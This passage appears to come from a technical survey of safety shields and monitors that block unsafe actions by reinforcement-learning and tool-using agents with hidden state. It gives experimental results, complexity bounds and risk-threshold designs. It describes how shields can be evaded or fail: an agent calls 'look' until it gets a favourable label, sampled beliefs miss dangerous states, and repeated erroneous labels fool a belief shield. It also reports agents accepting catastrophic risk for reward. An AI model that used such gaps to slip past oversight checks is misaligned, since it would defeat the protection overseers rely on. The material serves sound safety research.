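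The shielded agents were expected to have zero violations, because the simulated worlds had exactly the transitions in the shield's model and the theorem already ruled violations out. The experiment mainly confirms that the software worked. The results for the unshielded agents are more informative, because they show how far the agents were from learning safety by themselves. These agents could also learn from a violation only after committing it.

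An unshielded DQN agent in Obstacle shows why the belief support alone didn't make the agents safe. The agent could have been in any of several cells, and moving south was risky from some of them. It still gave south an estimated value of 784, against 733 for the next best move. It went south twice and hit an obstacle. An agent that maximises average reward will accept a small chance of disaster if the likely gain is large enough.

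Carr and colleagues then gave an unshielded agent in Obstacle the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed. A shielded agent with only the raw observation still earned far more reward. This result matters to anyone who would rather advise an agent than block it, but it doesn't settle whether advice would be enough for a language model. A language model can read an instruction that explains the list, while the small network had to learn what it meant by trial and error.

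### Speed of learning

The shield also helped the agents learn faster. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore had successful runs to learn from at the start, while the unshielded one mostly had crashes.

The state estimator also improved learning, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only raw observations needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn to infer its position from them. It learned quickly when given the belief support as input. Shields improved learning even for agents that already had the estimator.

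Without either kind of help, an agent could learn to stay safe without doing its task. In Avoid, it learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots never visited, which earned an average reward of −100, compared with a best possible score of 991. The tasks were hard because the state was hidden. When Carr and colleagues made the six worlds fully visible, REINFORCE quickly found the best strategy in all of them, even without a shield.

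In a later paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) report that unshielded agents successfully completed 25% of runs during learning and 40% afterwards. Agents with a shield completed 90% and 95%. Agents with a shield assembled from smaller ones, which they developed for larger grids, completed 75% and 95%, also with no violations.

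The benefits were uneven, however. In Evade, a random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one, and the shield improved the learning agent only marginally. The shield helped little there because the moves it blocked rarely led to a collision when an unshielded agent made them. DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best strategy even with a shield.

In Refuel, the shield could make performance worse. It forced the rover to turn back and recharge before straying too far from a station, so the rover sometimes needed several attempts to cross. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover did better by risking running out of energy. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded rover ran out of time. The unshielded rover's advantage disappeared in longer episodes.

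### Taking the shield away

Shielded agents may eventually be able to do without the shield if they learn good habits. Carr and colleagues kept the shield on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. The gradual method let the agent begin to experience the consequences of bad actions while the shield still stopped most of them.

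| Setting (REINFORCE, average over six tasks) | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The agent did badly when the shield was switched off suddenly because the mask had always kept it from choosing dangerous actions, so it had never needed to learn which ones they were. When the shield was removed gradually, the agent kept almost all of the benefit, with rewards close to those of the agent that was always shielded.

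But the guarantee ends as soon as the shield starts allowing actions it used to block. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing the shield out where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical. Five violations might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into things, but would not be for an agent that can delete live databases.

### When every observation can be wrong

Observations in the six worlds were fairly reliable and informative. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested the same kind of shield on four systems, most of which had less reliable or less informative observations.

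It did well on CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The observations almost identify the state, and 97–99% of runs ended safely without the shield ever blocking every action. On a version of Refuel that hid more of the rover's condition, there were too many supports to compute a shield.

The results on Obstacle were much worse than in the earlier experiments. Scarbro and Mangal used a slightly larger grid and added noise to the observations, so the agent had only three unreliable signals to distinguish 50 states. In 98–99% of runs, the agent reached a point where the shield blocked every action. The remaining 1–2% ended in failure, which could not have happened if the shield's model had been correct. They computed the shield from estimated observation probabilities but tested it with slightly different ones, so the agent may have received an observation that the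 model treated as impossible.

The shield failed most clearly on TaxiNet, in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The model has only 16 states, and its error rates come from a real image classifier. The winning region was empty, so the shield blocked almost every run from the first step. The classifier confused the aircraft's positions often enough that every support contained states that needed conflicting actions. As with "look", further pictures couldn't rule out a dangerous position. Shields that kept the probabilities let many more TaxiNet runs finish, but they also let some fail.

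## How hard is the computation, and what brings the cost down?

Scarbro and Mangal could not compute a shield for their version of Refuel because it had too many supports. The number of supports can become very large even with a few hidden facts, and no algorithm avoids exponential time on every model. Researchers have still computed shields for models with thousands of states, and in one case more than a million, by using structure that those models happen to have.

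### Counting the supports

Suppose the safety of a call depends on k hidden yes-or-no facts, such as whether a table is live, whether it has a backup and whether it shares a storage volume with another system. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are 2^k states. A support is any non-empty set of states, so there can be 2^(2^k) − 1 supports.

| Hidden facts | States | Possible supports |
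|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A program that checked a million supports a second would need about 72 minutes for five facts and more than 580,000 years for six.

These figures assume that the agent observes nothing. If each state produces one fixed observation, a support can contain only states that share an observation. The number of possible supports is then the sum of 2^m − 1 over all observations, where m is the number of states that produce the observation. This greatly reduces the count in the grid worlds of Junges and colleagues. Evade has 4,232 states and 2,202 observations, which gives about 110 million supports. Obstacle has only 37 states, but they share four observations, so it has about 1.1 billion supports.

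### Why no algorithm is always fast

A problem is in EXPTIME if some algorithm solves it in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ or 2^(n²) steps for an input of size n. It is EXPTIME-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in EXPTIME, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any of them into it. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no EXPTIME-complete problem has one. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

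*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) collects or proves the results in the table. Each result is about deciding whether some strategy meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Visible state, probability one | Hidden state, probability one | Hidden state, any probability above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
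| Reach a goal | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| Return to a goal infinitely often | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Enter bad states only finitely often | polynomial time | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Combinations of such long-run goals | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |

The first row covers avoid specifications. Reach-avoid specifications belong in the second row, because if the agent can never leave a bad state, reaching the goal with probability one requires avoiding the bad states. Both kinds of shield are therefore hard to compute in the worst case, but an algorithm exists.

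Chatterjee and colleagues prove that reaching a goal is hard by turning a certain kind of Turing machine and its input into a small POMDP in which the agent can win exactly when the machine accepts the input. EXPTIME lower bounds like this one follow from the time hierarchy theorem, a proven result that programs with enough extra running time can solve more problems. They therefore do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

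### Goals that never end

An endless version of the table example shows why long-run goals are harder. Suppose the agent has no "verify" tool and has to clean up an infinite series of tables, each with a 0.3 probability of being live and having no backup. It must keep deleting tables forever, but it may destroy data only finitely many times.

The agent can do this with probability one by making one backup before the first deletion, two before the second, and so on. The risk for the nth table is then 0.3/10ⁿ, so the expected number of tables destroyed over the infinite series is 1/30. A fixed number of backups per table would not be enough. With ten, the risk each time is only 3 in 100 billion, but over an infinite series the agent would still destroy data infinitely often.

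So the agent needs a counter with no upper limit. The support doesn't help, because it contains L before every deletion, however many backups the agent has made. An algorithm that used only supports would wrongly report that no strategy works. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure.

This need for unlimited memory causes the undecidability for probability-one goals. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) proved in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that if strategies may use only finite memory, all the long-run goals in the table become EXPTIME-complete, whether they must be met with probability one or only with probability above zero. The restriction matters little in practice, since every real program has finite memory.

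However, remembering only the support may not be enough. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a model in which some finite-memory strategy enters the bad states only finitely often, but no strategy that remembers only the support does. For this goal, they prove that if any finite number of memory states is enough in a model with n states, then 2^(6n) is enough, which is about a billion for n = 5. A shield that only has to keep an agent out of bad states and let it finish one task needs no memory beyond the support.

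### Why nobody can always find the best policy

A designer might ask for the policy with the highest probability of success instead of requiring certainty. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. So no algorithm can always find the best policy and its probability of success, because that would answer the same question. The result also covers total reward, average reward and the avoidance of bad states, as well as approximate versions of these problems.

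The proof builds on a similar result for agents that receive no useful observations, so a plan is just a list of actions. A program could try every list of one action, then every list of two, and so on, stopping when it found one above the threshold. If no such list exists, the program runs forever, and there is no general rule for when to stop searching. A limit on the number of steps would solve this, because it would leave only finitely many lists to try.

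A model has only finitely many supports, so a search over them eventually runs out of new ones, but beliefs may never repeat. In the table example, every backup divides the probability of L by ten, so the belief acts as a counter of backups with no upper limit. With suitable actions, such counters can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that always answered the threshold question could therefore decide whether any program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

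An algorithm can therefore decide whether a safe strategy exists for a shield that tolerates no risk, though it may take exponential time. No algorithm can do this for every model if the shield tolerates a 1% risk over an unlimited number of steps. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for models that give only a range for each transition probability. Deciding whether a strategy can avoid bad states with probability one is still EXPTIME-complete, and deciding whether one can keep the risk within a given threshold is still undecidable.

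### Environments that reveal their state

Some of these problems become decidable if the agent regularly finds out exactly what state it is in. Belly and colleagues define two versions of this condition:

- A model is *weakly revealing* if, whatever the agent does, with probability one it can work out the exact state infinitely often.
- A model is *strongly revealing* if every possible transition has some chance, however small, of producing an observation that identifies the new state with certainty.

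Under the weak condition, deciding whether an agent can, with probability one, enter bad states only finitely often becomes EXPTIME-complete. Some combinations of long-run goals remain undecidable. Under the strong condition, all the probability-one questions in the table are decidable in exponential time, and algorithms need only the supports. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that in strongly revealing models an exponential-time algorithm can also approximate the best probability of success as closely as desired.

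The table example meets neither condition. The agent can call "look" forever without being sure of the state, and even a "good" from "verify" leaves both T and B possible. To make the model strongly revealing, every tool would need to occasionally return the exact state. A test environment that somebody keeps resetting to a known state would be weakly revealing, provided the agent always sees a message at each reset.

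It also helps if the hidden facts never change. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) studies an agent that sees the current state but doesn't know which of several fixed environments it is in. Deciding whether the agent can avoid bad states or reach a goal with probability one is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm needs only polynomial memory, though it may still take exponential time. The model would suit an agent that can see everything except whether a database is live or a test copy, but not the table example, where a backup can fail without the agent noticing.

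Another option is to accept an incomplete answer. The method in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) finds strategies for long-run goals by analysing supports. It may guarantee a lower probability of success than the best possible one, because some successful strategies depend on more than the support.

### Searching for strategies instead of listing supports

The complexity results describe the worst case, and many models are easier. Junges and colleagues therefore search for simple strategies, in which the agent's choice depends only on its latest observation. One such strategy can win from a very large number of supports.

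Their method uses a logic solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The solver decides which actions the strategy uses after each observation and which states it can then reach. The conditions are that no reachable state is bad, and that every reachable state has a possible next step that brings the agent closer to the goal. The search works as follows:

1. Ask the solver for a simple strategy that wins from at least one support not yet in the winning region.
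2. Add all the supports from which this strategy wins.
3. Add a shortcut, an imaginary action that means "follow this strategy from now on". It leads to the goal from states where the strategy wins, and to a bad state from all others.
4. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

The shortcuts make up for the limits of simple strategies. In one example, three cells of a maze look identical to the agent. It must go north from two of them and south from the third, which no simple strategy can do. But once the solver has found a winning strategy for the cells further north, the agent can go north first and then take the shortcut, which later leads it south through the third cell.

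The program also needs to store only the largest winning supports, because every subset of a winning support is winning. In the table example with "verify", it stores the single set {T, L, B} instead of all seven supports.

Junges and colleagues ran the search on one laptop core with a 15-minute limit. They compared the search with a complete method, which analyses all the supports using a compressed representation.

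| World | States | Supports | First winning strategy from the start | Full search | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | under 1 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s | out of memory |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | 350,000 | 17 s | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | out of time |
| Evade, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | out of time |
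| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | out of time |

The search can miss winning supports that need more complicated strategies. The shield then blocks some safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one. Junges and colleagues report that the search found the whole winning region on their twelve benchmarks, but this is hard to confirm because the complete method finished on only three of them.

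For the same reason, a designer can stop the search early and still have a valid shield. In the larger Rocks world, the winning region contained about 1.8 × 10¹³ supports when the search first found a way to win from the start. By the end it contained 7.7 × 10²⁵, which gives the agent far more freedom.

### Dividing the model into parts

A model that is too large to analyse whole can sometimes be split into smaller parts. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) divide a grid world into rooms to build what they call a factored shield. Their program first computes the winning region for the room that contains the goal. It then treats the safe entrances to that room as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and works outwards until nothing changes.

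The largest case was a version of Rocks with about 1.2 million states and 18 million transitions. Computing a shield for the undivided model exceeded the one-hour limit on a smaller version with 37,000 states, and it also failed on a Refuel world with only 1,081 states.

The factored region can be too small, however. In one of their examples, a robot's only safe route from a certain cell goes back into the previous room before heading for the goal. The factored method misses this route because it requires that the robot can leave the previous room safely from every cell where it might land. The shield therefore wrongly treats the original cell as losing. Someone also has to find a good way to divide the model, and Sheng and colleagues leave a general method to future work.

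In their paper on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues also divide the model, but they compute a separate shield for each part. Each part includes the states just outside its border, so that its shield can block a step into danger next door. If the support spreads over several parts, each shield looks only at the states in its own part, and an action passes only if all the shields allow it:

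ν(U) = ν₁(U₁) ∩ ν₂(U₂) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Uₙ)

Here Uᵢ is the piece of the support in part i. The shields can be computed in parallel, and each computation covers far fewer supports.

| World | States in whole model | Time, whole model | States in a part | Time, divided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | out of time | 145 | 1,605 s |
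| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | out of time | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The paper says that its method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but the state counts it reports show a smaller gain. The largest model of known size that the method solved has about five times as many states as the largest one solved whole. The claim may refer to the number of supports, which grows much faster. For a 16 × 16 version of Evade, the program ran out of time before it could count the states of the whole model, but it computed the divided shield in 9,601 seconds.

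Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of allowed actions reaches a bad state, but not that the agent will always have an allowed action. A bad division can leave it with none. Suppose a designer divided the earlier migration example according to which server the agent must stop. Each shield would account for only one server and allow the migration to start. Once it was running, one shield would allow only stopping the first server and the other only stopping the second, so no action would pass both. Separating states that the agent can't tell apart is therefore risky.

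### Keeping a visible resource out of the state

An agent may also have a limited resource, such as battery charge, a spending budget or a quota of requests. With a capacity of 1,000, including the resource level in the state would multiply the number of states by about a thousand. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) avoids this by storing one threshold τ(U, a) for each support U and action a. The shield allows the action only if the current level is at least τ(U, a). One threshold is enough because having more of the resource never makes an action less safe.

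The program sets each threshold to the smallest battery level from which the agent can still reach the goal without running out. Recharging makes this harder because the agent may be unable to continue safely from a station even with a full battery. The program removes such stations and recomputes the thresholds until no such stations remain. Its running time is still exponential in the number of states, but adding a digit to the battery capacity increases it very little.

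Ajdarów and colleagues computed a shield for an electric car in Manhattan, with 22,434 states, in 65 seconds. The shield for an underwater vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid took 494 seconds, although its model had only 400 states. The car's shield was probably faster to compute because very little of the car's state is hidden. For each of the model's 7,478 observations, the only unknown is whether traffic is low, medium or peak. That allows at most seven supports per observation, or about 52,000 in total. The underwater vehicle has a noisy position sensor, so its possible positions can form many more supports.

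Vehicles with the shield never ran out of energy. Without it, the underwater vehicle lasted to the end in only 6% of runs on the largest grid, and the car in 99%. The car reached its destination within the time limit slightly less often with the shield (50% of runs) than without it (56%).

The method requires the agent to see the resource level and to recognise when it is at a recharging point. A spending budget that the agent can look up would meet the first condition, unlike a quota that other users also draw on without the agent seeing their use.

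### What the shield costs while the agent runs

All four methods do the heavy computation before the agent starts. Sheng and colleagues store only the winning region and check proposed actions against it as needed, so they don't have to list all the allowed actions for every support.

The support takes little space to store because the shield needs only one bit per state of the model to record whether that state is possible. This holds even when the agent needs an enormous number of memory states. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove that an agent can need that many, using a version of the earlier machine whose loops look identical from outside. If the machine has ten loops whose lengths are the first ten prime numbers, a safe strategy must be able to count to 6,469,693,230. But the model has only about 130 states, so the shield can record the support in about 130 bits.

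Sheng et al. and Ajdarów et al. both put their shields around POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating thousands of possible futures. The times per decision below include this planning.

| Model | States | Computing the shield | Decision without shield | Decision with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 | 64 | 11 s | 1.9 s | 3.2 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 | 400 | 494 s | 29 s | 34 s |
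| Electric car, Manhattan | 22,434 | 65 s | 13.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Rocks, 9 × 9, factored shield | 1.2 million | not reported | 0.87 s | 1.4 s |

The planner takes most of the computation time, and a shield can reduce that time by removing actions the planner would otherwise have to explore. In a 6 × 6 Refuel world, a decision took 0.84 seconds without a shield and 0.14 seconds when the shield removed unsafe actions before planning began.

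That version was fast, but it checked only the next action, so the planner still simulated unsafe later moves and counted their rewards. The agent's return was usually higher when the shield also checked every action inside the simulations. On the largest Rocks world, the average return was 540 with these extra checks and −119 without them. An unshielded agent's return was 1,008, but it entered unsafe states about twice per run.

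POMCP saves time by representing the belief as a sample of possible states, which can undermine the guarantee. Sheng and colleagues, who started with 10,000 samples, warn that the sample may miss an unsafe state. In the table example, the probability of L is 0.0045% after one "test" label and three backups. A random sample of 10,000 states would contain no L about 64% of the time, and a shield that treated such a sample as the full support would allow the deletion. Tracking the exact support avoids this error.

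Scarbro and Mangal move more of the work to runtime. Beforehand, they compute which actions are safe in each true state, as if nothing were hidden, so they don't have to list supports. Before each action, their shield then solves linear programs to bound the beliefs consistent with what the agent has done and observed, which adds computation to every decision.

A shield based on supports needs recomputing when a tool gains a new way to fail or a new output, but not when only the probabilities change, for example if backups start to fail more often. A company that changes its systems every week would have to repeat this supposedly one-time computation often.

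## What if some risk is acceptable, or the model is uncertain?

A shield that tracks beliefs can allow a deletion without ruling out L, if L is unlikely enough. Its designer sets a risk threshold, the largest probability of harm at which the shield still allows an action. In the table example, one "test" label lowers the probability of L to 4.5%, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows the deletion. A shield with a 1% threshold blocks it until the agent also makes a backup, which lowers the probability to 0.45%.

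Neither shield needs the "verify" tool to allow the deletion, whereas a support-based shield does. But the risks of the allowed actions add up over a long task. The shield also relies on exact probabilities, which may be wrong.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has to delete twenty such tables, all unrelated. For each one it calls "look", gets "test" and deletes the table. Each deletion has a 1 in 22 chance of destroying data, so the 5% threshold allows it. The probability that all twenty are harmless is (21/22)²⁰, or about 39%, so the agent has about a 61% chance of destroying data. If it makes a backup before each deletion, that chance is still about 9%.

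Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a general limit of this kind. If a shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ at 5% and n at 20, the limit is 64%. To guarantee a total below 5% over those twenty steps, a designer would have to set λ at about 0.26%. For the table, one "test" label and two backups would meet that threshold, since they lower the probability of L to 0.045%. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state, starts in a safe one and always has an allowed action.

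A shield can also limit the total risk directly by adding up the risks it has already allowed. The probability that at least one deletion destroys data can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. With a total allowance of 5%, one deletion after a single label uses 4.5 percentage points and leaves 0.5. If the agent makes a backup each time, it can delete eleven tables. It can delete more by making more backups for each new table, as in the endless clean-up described earlier.

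### Why the shield has to guess what the agent would have done

A running sum is safe but stricter than necessary. If an agent reaches a dangerous step in only one run out of a hundred, that step adds a hundredth of its risk to the total, but the running sum includes all of it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a shield can allow while keeping the total risk below a limit. The paper assumes that the agent and the shield see the true state and that the shield has an exact model.

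The standard probabilistic shield, called a δ-shield, has no such limit. It blocks an action only if it is riskier than the safest available one by more than a fixed factor. To see how this fails, suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. Each time, it can take a harmless action or one that fails with probability 10%. It then faces a 10% risk that it can't avoid after both choices. Its total risk is 10% if it takes neither risky action, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both.

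Now suppose the limit is 20%, and the δ-shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest. At the first choice, the risky action leads to a total of 19%, which is less than twice 10%, so the shield allows it. The shield treats the second choice the same way because it keeps no record of the first. The agent takes both risky actions and exceeds the limit. The same rule is too strict when a completely safe action exists, because twice zero is zero and the shield blocks every action with any risk.

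A safe shield that allows some risk must therefore keep a record of what has happened, but even a complete record is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent works on table A or table B. Both tables are live and have no backup, and the total risk of losing data must not exceed 50%. An agent that would delete only A meets this limit, because A comes up half the time, and so does an agent that would delete only B. An agent that would delete whichever table it gets destroys data every time.

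If A comes up and the agent tries to delete it, the shield can't tell whether the agent would have left B alone. Blocking the deletion interferes with an agent that was within the limit. If the shield allows it, and also allows the deletion of B when B comes up, the third agent can delete whichever one comes up and exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a model in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because no agent may take a risk on any branch.

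They offer several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield can't see. It keeps a total of the extra risk taken so far:

extra risk = Σ Pr(reaching step k) · (risk of the choice made at step k − lowest possible risk at step k)

The shield allows risky choices until the total risk they add would exceed the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable risk. With two choices and a limit of 20%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The first risky action adds 9 points. The agent then reaches the second choice with probability 0.9, so a second risky action would add another 8.1 points. The shield blocks it because the total would be 17.1. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let the risk exceed the limit when there are several branches. In the coin-toss example, it lets the agent delete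 either table.

A *pessimistic* shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It always stays within the risk limit, but it blocks both deletions in the coin-toss example. In experiments, it was about as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

Between these two are *saturated* shields, which keep to the limit but couldn't allow any further strategy without breaking it. One such shield allows the deletion of A and always blocks the deletion of B, while another does the reverse. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they approximate one using a log of the agent's past choices. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then goes through the log and adds each choice to the allowed list if the worst combination of listed choices would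 still keep to the limit. The order matters, because adding a useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit to add a useful one later.

An online version needs no log. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it in the next run. The shield must not change during a run. If it did, in the coin-toss example it would start with an empty list, add whichever table came up, and so allow both deletions.

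The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each entry for a shield gives the total risk and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | Risk without a shield | Shield with no avoidable risk | δ-shield (fixed margin instead of a factor) | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, allows 77% | 47.9%, allows 100% | 5.0%, allows 85% |
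| Small drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, allows 21% | 24.0%, allows 100% | 20.0%, allows 66% |
| Large drone grid, 5% | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16% | 0%, allows 16% | 5.0%, allows 26% |
| Large drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16% | 13.9%, allows 92% | 20.0%, allows 74% |

The δ-shield often behaved as if it were either switched off or set to zero risk. The shields built from logs used the permitted risk almost exactly, although on the large drone grid with a 5% limit they still blocked about three quarters of the actions. The online version allowed slightly less risk. The slowest of these shields made about 700 decisions a second, so speed would not be a problem for a tool-using agent.

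### Three labels from one mistake

These calculations assume the probabilities are right. If label errors are independent, three "test" labels in a row lower the probability of L to about 0.06%, and a shield with a 0.1% threshold allows the deletion.

But if all three labels come from the same configuration file, and the file is wrong for one table in ten, the probability of L is still 4.5%, about 77 times the shield's estimate. Checking "look" once on each of many tables would not reveal the problem, because the error rate is 10% whether the errors are independent or shared.

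Researchers have developed several ways for shields and monitors to handle an uncertain model. Most address uncertainty about the size of a probability. The repeated label is a different problem, because the model wrongly treats the label's errors as independent.

### Ranges for the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal replace each observation probability with a range, which turns the POMDP into an interval POMDP. They calculate the ranges from labelled data with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find which error rates are consistent with a count of errors. For example, if "look" is wrong for 10 of 100 tables, the 95% range for its error rate is 4.9% to 17.6%.

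Their shield builds on an ordinary shield for visible states, which for the table allows deletion in T and B but not in L. The probability that an action is safe under a belief b is then

φ(a, b) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s in which the ordinary shield allows a

If the error rates are given as ranges, the shield has a set of possible beliefs instead of one. It allows an action only if φ(a, b) is at least β for every belief in the set. With the range above for both kinds of table, the probability of L after one "test" label is between 2.2% and 8.4%. A shield with β at 95% therefore blocks the deletion, although it would have allowed it under the single estimate of 4.5%.

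The exact set of possible beliefs can have too many corners to store, so the shield keeps only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. These bounds include every possible belief and some impossible ones, so the shield may block actions that the exact set would allow, but the bounds never cause it to overlook a dangerous belief.

If the ranges contain the true error rates, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability of staying in the safe set after any action the ordinary shield allows. The guarantee weakens with every step, as in the example with twenty tables. On TaxiNet, where γ was 1, a level of β = 95% guaranteed only a 36% chance of staying safe for twenty steps, though 66% of runs avoided failure in practice.

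The next table compares shields on TaxiNet, with error rates drawn at random from the ranges. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief support | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Single belief, β = 95% | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Single belief, β = 90% | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Set of beliefs, β = 90% | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Using ranges prevented some failures but left more runs stuck than a single belief did at the same level. A decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief. That is still fast enough for a language model agent, but the method was too slow to use on the two larger models, which had 82 and 344 states.

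The design itself may cause some of the stuck runs. The ordinary shield assumes the agent will see the true state later, so the lifted shield can lead the agent into the same kind of dead end as in the migration example.

The ranges would make the mistake from the repeated wrong label smaller but would not prevent it. They allow the error rate to be as high as 17.6% and to change from one step to the next, but each update still treats the label as new evidence. After three "test" labels, the highest probability of L that the ranges allow is 0.42%, so a shield with a 1% threshold would allow the deletion when the true risk is 4.5%.

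### Sets of states that probably contain the right one

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of modelling the observations. This method makes a classifier return a set of possible answers rather than one. It requires calibration examples, which are inputs with known answers that the classifier has not trained on. For each example, a program records a score, which is high if the classifier gave the right answer a low probability. The program then picks a cutoff that is at least as high as, say, 95% of the scores. For a new input, it returns every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

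The set then contains the right answer with at least 95% probability if the calibration examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source, for example, are exchangeable.

The conformal shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. At the 95% level, a "test" label in the table example gives the set {T}, so the shield allows the deletion. A "live" label gives {T, L}, so the shield blocks it. These sets contain the true state 97% of the time. At the 99% level, both labels give {T, L}, so neither label is enough for the shield to allow the deletion.

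This shield uses only the latest observation. Three identical labels give the same set as one, so repeating the wrong label can't make the shield overconfident. But the shield doesn't detect the error either, and at the 95% level it allows the deletion at a risk of 4.5%.

Ignoring the history can also do harm. If label errors are independent, an agent working on a live table can call "look" until it returns "test", which takes ten calls on average. The conformal shield then allows the deletion, whereas a shield that tracks a belief would have counted the earlier "live" labels. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because when an agent waits for a particular label before acting, the example it acts on is no longer typical.

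Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that exchangeability may fail because a shielded agent visits different states from those in the calibration data. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded agent and repeating the process. Their theorem about accumulated risk applies only when perception is perfect, and they leave a safety guarantee for agents with imperfect perception to future work.

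They tested the shield on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway, using 5,500 camera images. The shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that used only the classifier's best guess. At higher confidence levels, however, the sets grew and the robot was very likely to get stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared this conformal shield with their own on the same simulated images. With the conformal shield at a confidence level of 99.5%, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, no runs got stuck, but 75% failed. A shield that tracked a single belief finished 38% of runs safely, compared with 25% for the conformal shield at its best setting. Tracking history evidently helped here, though none of these shields made the task safe.

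### Monitors learned from recorded runs

The interval POMDP shield assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Skurka and colleagues instead learn them from simulated runs in which the true state is visible. Their model is an interval hidden Markov model, which has hidden states, observations and a range for each transition probability, but no actions for an agent to choose. The resulting monitor only estimates risk, so a shield would also need a rule for deciding what to block.

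Each range starts out covering almost everything from 0 to 1 and narrows as data comes in. When the monitor reads a trace τ, it reports the highest risk under any model H that fits the ranges:

M(τ) = max over H of the expected risk given τ

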